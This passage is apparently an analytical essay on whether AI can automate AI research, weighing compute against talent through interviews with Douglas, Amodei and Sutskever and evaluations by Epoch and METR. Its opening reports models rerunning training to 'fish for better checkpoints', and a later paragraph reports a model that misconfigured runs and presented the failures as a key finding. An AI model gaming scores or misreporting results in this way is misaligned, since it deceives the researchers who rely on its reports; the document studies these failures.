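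Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and letting chance produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is a problem for Douglas's argument because easily scored metrics are also easy to game, and a model rewarded for a lower loss may learn to repeat runs until it gets a lucky score.

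Newer models still fell short of the SDPO paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several negative experiments. This is almost exactly Sutskever's problem of telling a bug from a wrong direction, and Fable 5.1 got it wrong. The method was known to work, so the problem was most likely in the implementation or the set-up.

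The test covers only one invention, and Epoch chose one that had succeeded. If even Shazeer's ideas fail 95% of the time, many good human researchers would also miss SDPO's gain with 3,000 GPU-hours. Owen and Bye give no figure for how people would do. They say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

A large lab could afford to train a model's taste in the way Douglas suggests. Ten thousand attempts of this size would take 30 million GPU-hours, or about $60 million at $2 an hour. But the model would learn what works in small experiments, and Douglas warned that some of those methods do harm at scale. Teaching it which ideas still work in the largest runs would take far more compute, and labs do too few of those runs to provide many examples.

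Epoch has also tried models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

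In November Epoch tested six models on such work, and none did any task to the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 65% in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new version closed about half of the remaining gap and OpenAI's made no progress. The models' weaknesses in the research tasks were mostly matters of taste. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

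They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That could make taste harder to train where there is no clear score, because a lab might use a model as the judge, and that model would reward the wrong work.

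## Talent: a few exceptional people, many researchers or millions of AI copies

It is less clear how many researchers a lab needs. In 2024 Patel suggested to Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that nobody was likely to discover a single algorithm that produces human-level AI overnight, and that progress would come from more and more researchers finding marginal improvements that add up. Douglas said this felt like "the correct story". Bricken compared a growing field to a population with more genetic recombination, which gives it more "shots on target".

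But Douglas also asked why labs couldn't add hundreds or thousands of people if the work was so valuable. Google had perhaps 180,000 employees, including many excellent engineers, and he had thought a lot about how the Gemini programme could use them. He called this a "very complex organizational problem" and offered no solution.

Limited compute partly explains why it is hard to speed up research by adding people. If a lab's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month, a hundred researchers can run ten each, but a thousand can run only one each. The lab gets the same number of results either way, so the extra 900 people help only if they choose better experiments or learn more from them.

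In both interviews, Bricken said that his own field, interpretability, was short of people. He told Patel in 2025 that his team had grown sixfold since he joined, but that there was still "never enough capacity". He was mentoring one project for a fellowship programme and had five he wanted done. Interpretability researchers mostly study models that already exist, so an extra person in the field probably needs less compute than one in pre-training.

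By then Douglas's view sounded closer to Bricken's. He described every part of building a model as a best effort under extreme time pressure, at companies trying desperately to find and train enough people. He guessed that teaching a model to handle tax paperwork might take one person-month, if anyone at a lab cared enough to do it. A lab can evidently be short of people in one area even when it has more people than its chips can support in another.

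Douglas is an odd example of an exceptional individual. He thought thousands of Google engineers, probably tens of thousands, could do a well-defined task as well as he could. He credited his impact to picking high-leverage problems that had gone unsolved, often because one team was waiting for another, and then arguing for a solution until it happened. He also said he did none of this alone, since he would start in one direction and persuade others to join him.

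The graduate programmes Douglas wanted had turned him down, and he was working as a management consultant and doing research at night when James Bradbury, then at Google, noticed the questions he was asking online. Bradbury hired him as an experiment in pairing an enthusiastic newcomer with the best engineers. Google repeated the experiment with a colleague who had never been to university, whom Douglas considers the stronger engineer. Two successes aren't enough to judge how often such experiments fail, but they suggest that exceptional researchers are scarce partly because the people who could find and teach them have little time.

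### The case for small, strong teams

In November 2024 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he thinks talent density beats talent mass. He imagined a company of 100 very able people, all committed to its mission, and another of 1,000 people, of whom 200 are like that and 800 are random employees of big technology firms. In the first, he said, people trust each other, and everyone they see sets a high standard. The second needs rules, checks and someone to settle political battles, which slow it down.

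The larger company has twice as many exceptional people, so the smaller one would produce more only if these losses were very large. If the other 800 people contributed nothing, each exceptional person in the larger company would have to lose more than half of their output. If each of the 800 contributed a tenth as much as an exceptional person, the loss would have to exceed 90%. Labs also don't hire at random, so the case for density would be weaker in a realistic choice.

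Anthropic grew from 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of 2024, then slowed down because Amodei thought companies reach an inflection point at around 1,000. By early 2026 it had 2,500. He may still be right about research teams, since a company with many customers needs a lot of staff who do no research.

Amodei told Fridman that a "single digit number of people" had driven the whole field forward by taking scaling seriously. He didn't credit them with unusual brilliance, and said he himself was no better at programming or having ideas than the hundreds of people he worked with, and in some ways worse. He saw a network with 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), wondered what would happen with 50 million, and plotted some graphs. He said anyone could have done this if someone had told them it was important.

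On this account, a few people mattered because so few were willing to try something that simple. More people of equal ability would have helped only if some of them had been just as open-minded. Amodei says Rich Sutton and the writer Gwern put forward the same idea, so others might soon have tried it without these particular people.

### Meta's bid for SSI

Ilya Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to buy SSI in 2025, while the lab was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross "in some sense said yes" and left for Meta, which let Gross turn a lot of his wealth into cash. Sutskever said nobody else at SSI had gone to Meta. He was answering a question about why a co-founder would leave a lab that was making breakthroughs, so he had a reason to emphasise the money.

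SSI had no product, so Meta would have been buying mainly its people and their unpublished ideas. The bid shows that Meta expected them to be extremely valuable, but not that the ideas worked or that talent matters more than compute. Expensive compute is itself a reason to pay researchers well. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on experiments, someone who makes them 2% more productive is worth $100 million a year.

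A company may also pay people for what they know about a rival's methods, or to keep them from joining a competitor, and the highest bidder may have overestimated them. Amodei gave another reason for caution when he told Fridman that any advantage Anthropic has in training usually comes from better infrastructure, better data or more careful filtering, which he called "practice and trade craft". One new employee brings only part of that, because the rest depends on how a team works together.

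### Amodei's argument from biology

Amodei's most detailed argument for the value of rare talent, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. His examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented and creative researchers.

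He gives three main reasons. The first is that a tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. This is good evidence against pure luck. If 50 discoveries fell at random among 10,000 biologists, there would be only about a 12% chance that anyone made more than one. But a first discovery also brings money, equipment and good students, which make a second more likely, so we can't tell from repeated success how much of the advantage is skill.

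The second reason is that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Amodei writes that scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The full history is a little less favourable to his argument. Biologists noticed the strange repeated sequences in 1987 but didn't show by experiment that they belonged to an immune system until 2007. In 2012 two teams independently worked out how to make that system cut chosen pieces of DNA. More researchers might have shortened the first 20 years, but the discovery made in the last five didn't depend on one person.

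That fits Douglas's remark to Patel in 2024 that several people typically make a big breakthrough at about the same time, because nobody can test an idea too far beyond the available tools. If two teams are close to the same discovery, losing the best researcher on one of them delays the discovery only slightly. Amodei also blames some delays on a lack of support for promising work, such as mRNA vaccines, but cleverer researchers wouldn't necessarily fix that, because it is the funders who misjudge the work.

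His third reason is that successful projects were often cheap, or afterthoughts that few people believed in. Cheap projects may produce most discoveries because there are so many of them. Imagine 1,000 cheap projects with a 1% chance of success and ten expensive ones with a 30% chance. About ten of the 13 expected discoveries would come from the cheap projects, although each expensive one was 30 times as likely to succeed. Having many people at work also makes accidental discoveries more likely. Bricken, who has a background in biology, finds it "comical" how many discoveries in the field were accidents, and gave penicillin as an example.

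Amodei adds that many discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

Even if all of this is right, it supports having more talented people, not limiting research to a few. It is also in tension with Amodei's view that cleverness matters little in AI. He could reply that AI researchers have already found their general method, scaling, while biologists still need new tools to get around the complexity of living things.

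### The "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei expects AI to supply the missing talent. In the same essay he defines "powerful AI" by six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels.
2. It can use whatever a person working remotely can, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
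3. It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The resources that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately or together, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks.

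He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". How much it could achieve depends on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he lists five things that could similarly limit what intelligence achieves. The right-hand column below applies his list to AI research.

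| Limit | Amodei's example | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Large training runs and new data centres take time |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the results to choose between theories | Labs do few of the large runs that show which methods hold up |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Researchers can't work out on paper which ideas will succeed |
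| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements | AI agents need permission to use chips and code |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors | The same limit applies to AI chips |

In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He also asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his view as a "strong belief" that powerful AI would come within a year or two, which is firmer than what he wrote.

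Soon afterwards he told Patel he was 90% sure that the country of geniuses would exist within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. His main technical doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify. One of his examples was a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, and his argument about biology depends on AI making discoveries of that kind.

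Amodei also told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it". By November 2026, METR's measured time horizons had come closer to the long, independent work in his definition, but models still did not meet Epoch's standard for its own staff.

### What copies of a researcher would add

Patel asked Douglas in 2024 whether a thousand AI copies of him would set off an intelligence explosion. Douglas thought AI could speed up research dramatically, but named compute as an important limit. How much compute limits progress depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

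None of the speakers offered a formula for this, so the one used here is invented: speed = compute^0.7 × researchers^0.3. The 0.7 comes from Douglas's guess about Gemini, and the 0.3 makes the exponents add up to 1, so that doubling both inputs doubles the speed. With fixed compute, a thousand times as many researchers would make research about eight times as fast, since 1,000^0.3 is 7.9. Going from 1,000 researchers to 50 million would make it about 26 times as fast. If instead neither input can replace the other, and compute is already the scarce one, extra researchers add no speed.

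AI copies also need chips to run on. If they took 30% of the lab's compute, leaving 70% for experiments, the eightfold gain would shrink to about sixfold. The formula also supports Amodei's case for small teams. With equal compute, the larger company in his comparison would gain only 23% from having 200 exceptional people instead of 100, so it would lose its lead if bureaucracy slowed all its work by a fifth.

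In early 2026 Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October and attributed this mostly to AI, which is evidence against the version in which extra researchers add nothing. Under the formula, a doubling with fixed compute would take about ten times as much research labour, or less if Anthropic's compute was growing too.

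AI could also speed up one good researcher instead of making many copies. Douglas told Patel in 2025 that even if models never matched Noam Shazeer's intuition, Shazeer at 100 times the speed would still be "kind of wild". Patel replied that Shazeer wouldn't have the compute to try all of his ideas. Suppose testing an idea takes a week, with three days of thinking and coding and four days of waiting for the experiment. At 100 times the speed, the three days shrink to 43 minutes, but the whole test still takes just over four days. Shazeer could start other experiments while he waited, but only until all his chips were in use.

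Sutskever had a different objection to copies. When Patel raised the idea of a million Ilyas on a server, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". If each idea has a 5% chance of working, trying 20 different ideas gives a 64% chance of at least one success, but if 20 copies all choose the same idea, the chance is only 5%. Copies could avoid this by dividing a list of ideas between them, but they would all tend to leave the same good ideas off the list.

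Similar thinking also makes mistakes harder to catch. Bricken suggested that a finding is more likely to be true if 20 out of 100 AI agents reach it. Such agreement is good evidence when the agents' errors are independent, but 20 copies of one model may all have made the same mistake.

Sutskever blames pre-training for the lack of variety, because labs train their models on much the same data. He sees more differences emerging in RL, where labs make different choices. He also thinks competition could help, because an agent that can see what the others are trying has a reason to try something else. Amodei's specially trained groups might add some variety too, although they would all start from the same pre-trained model.
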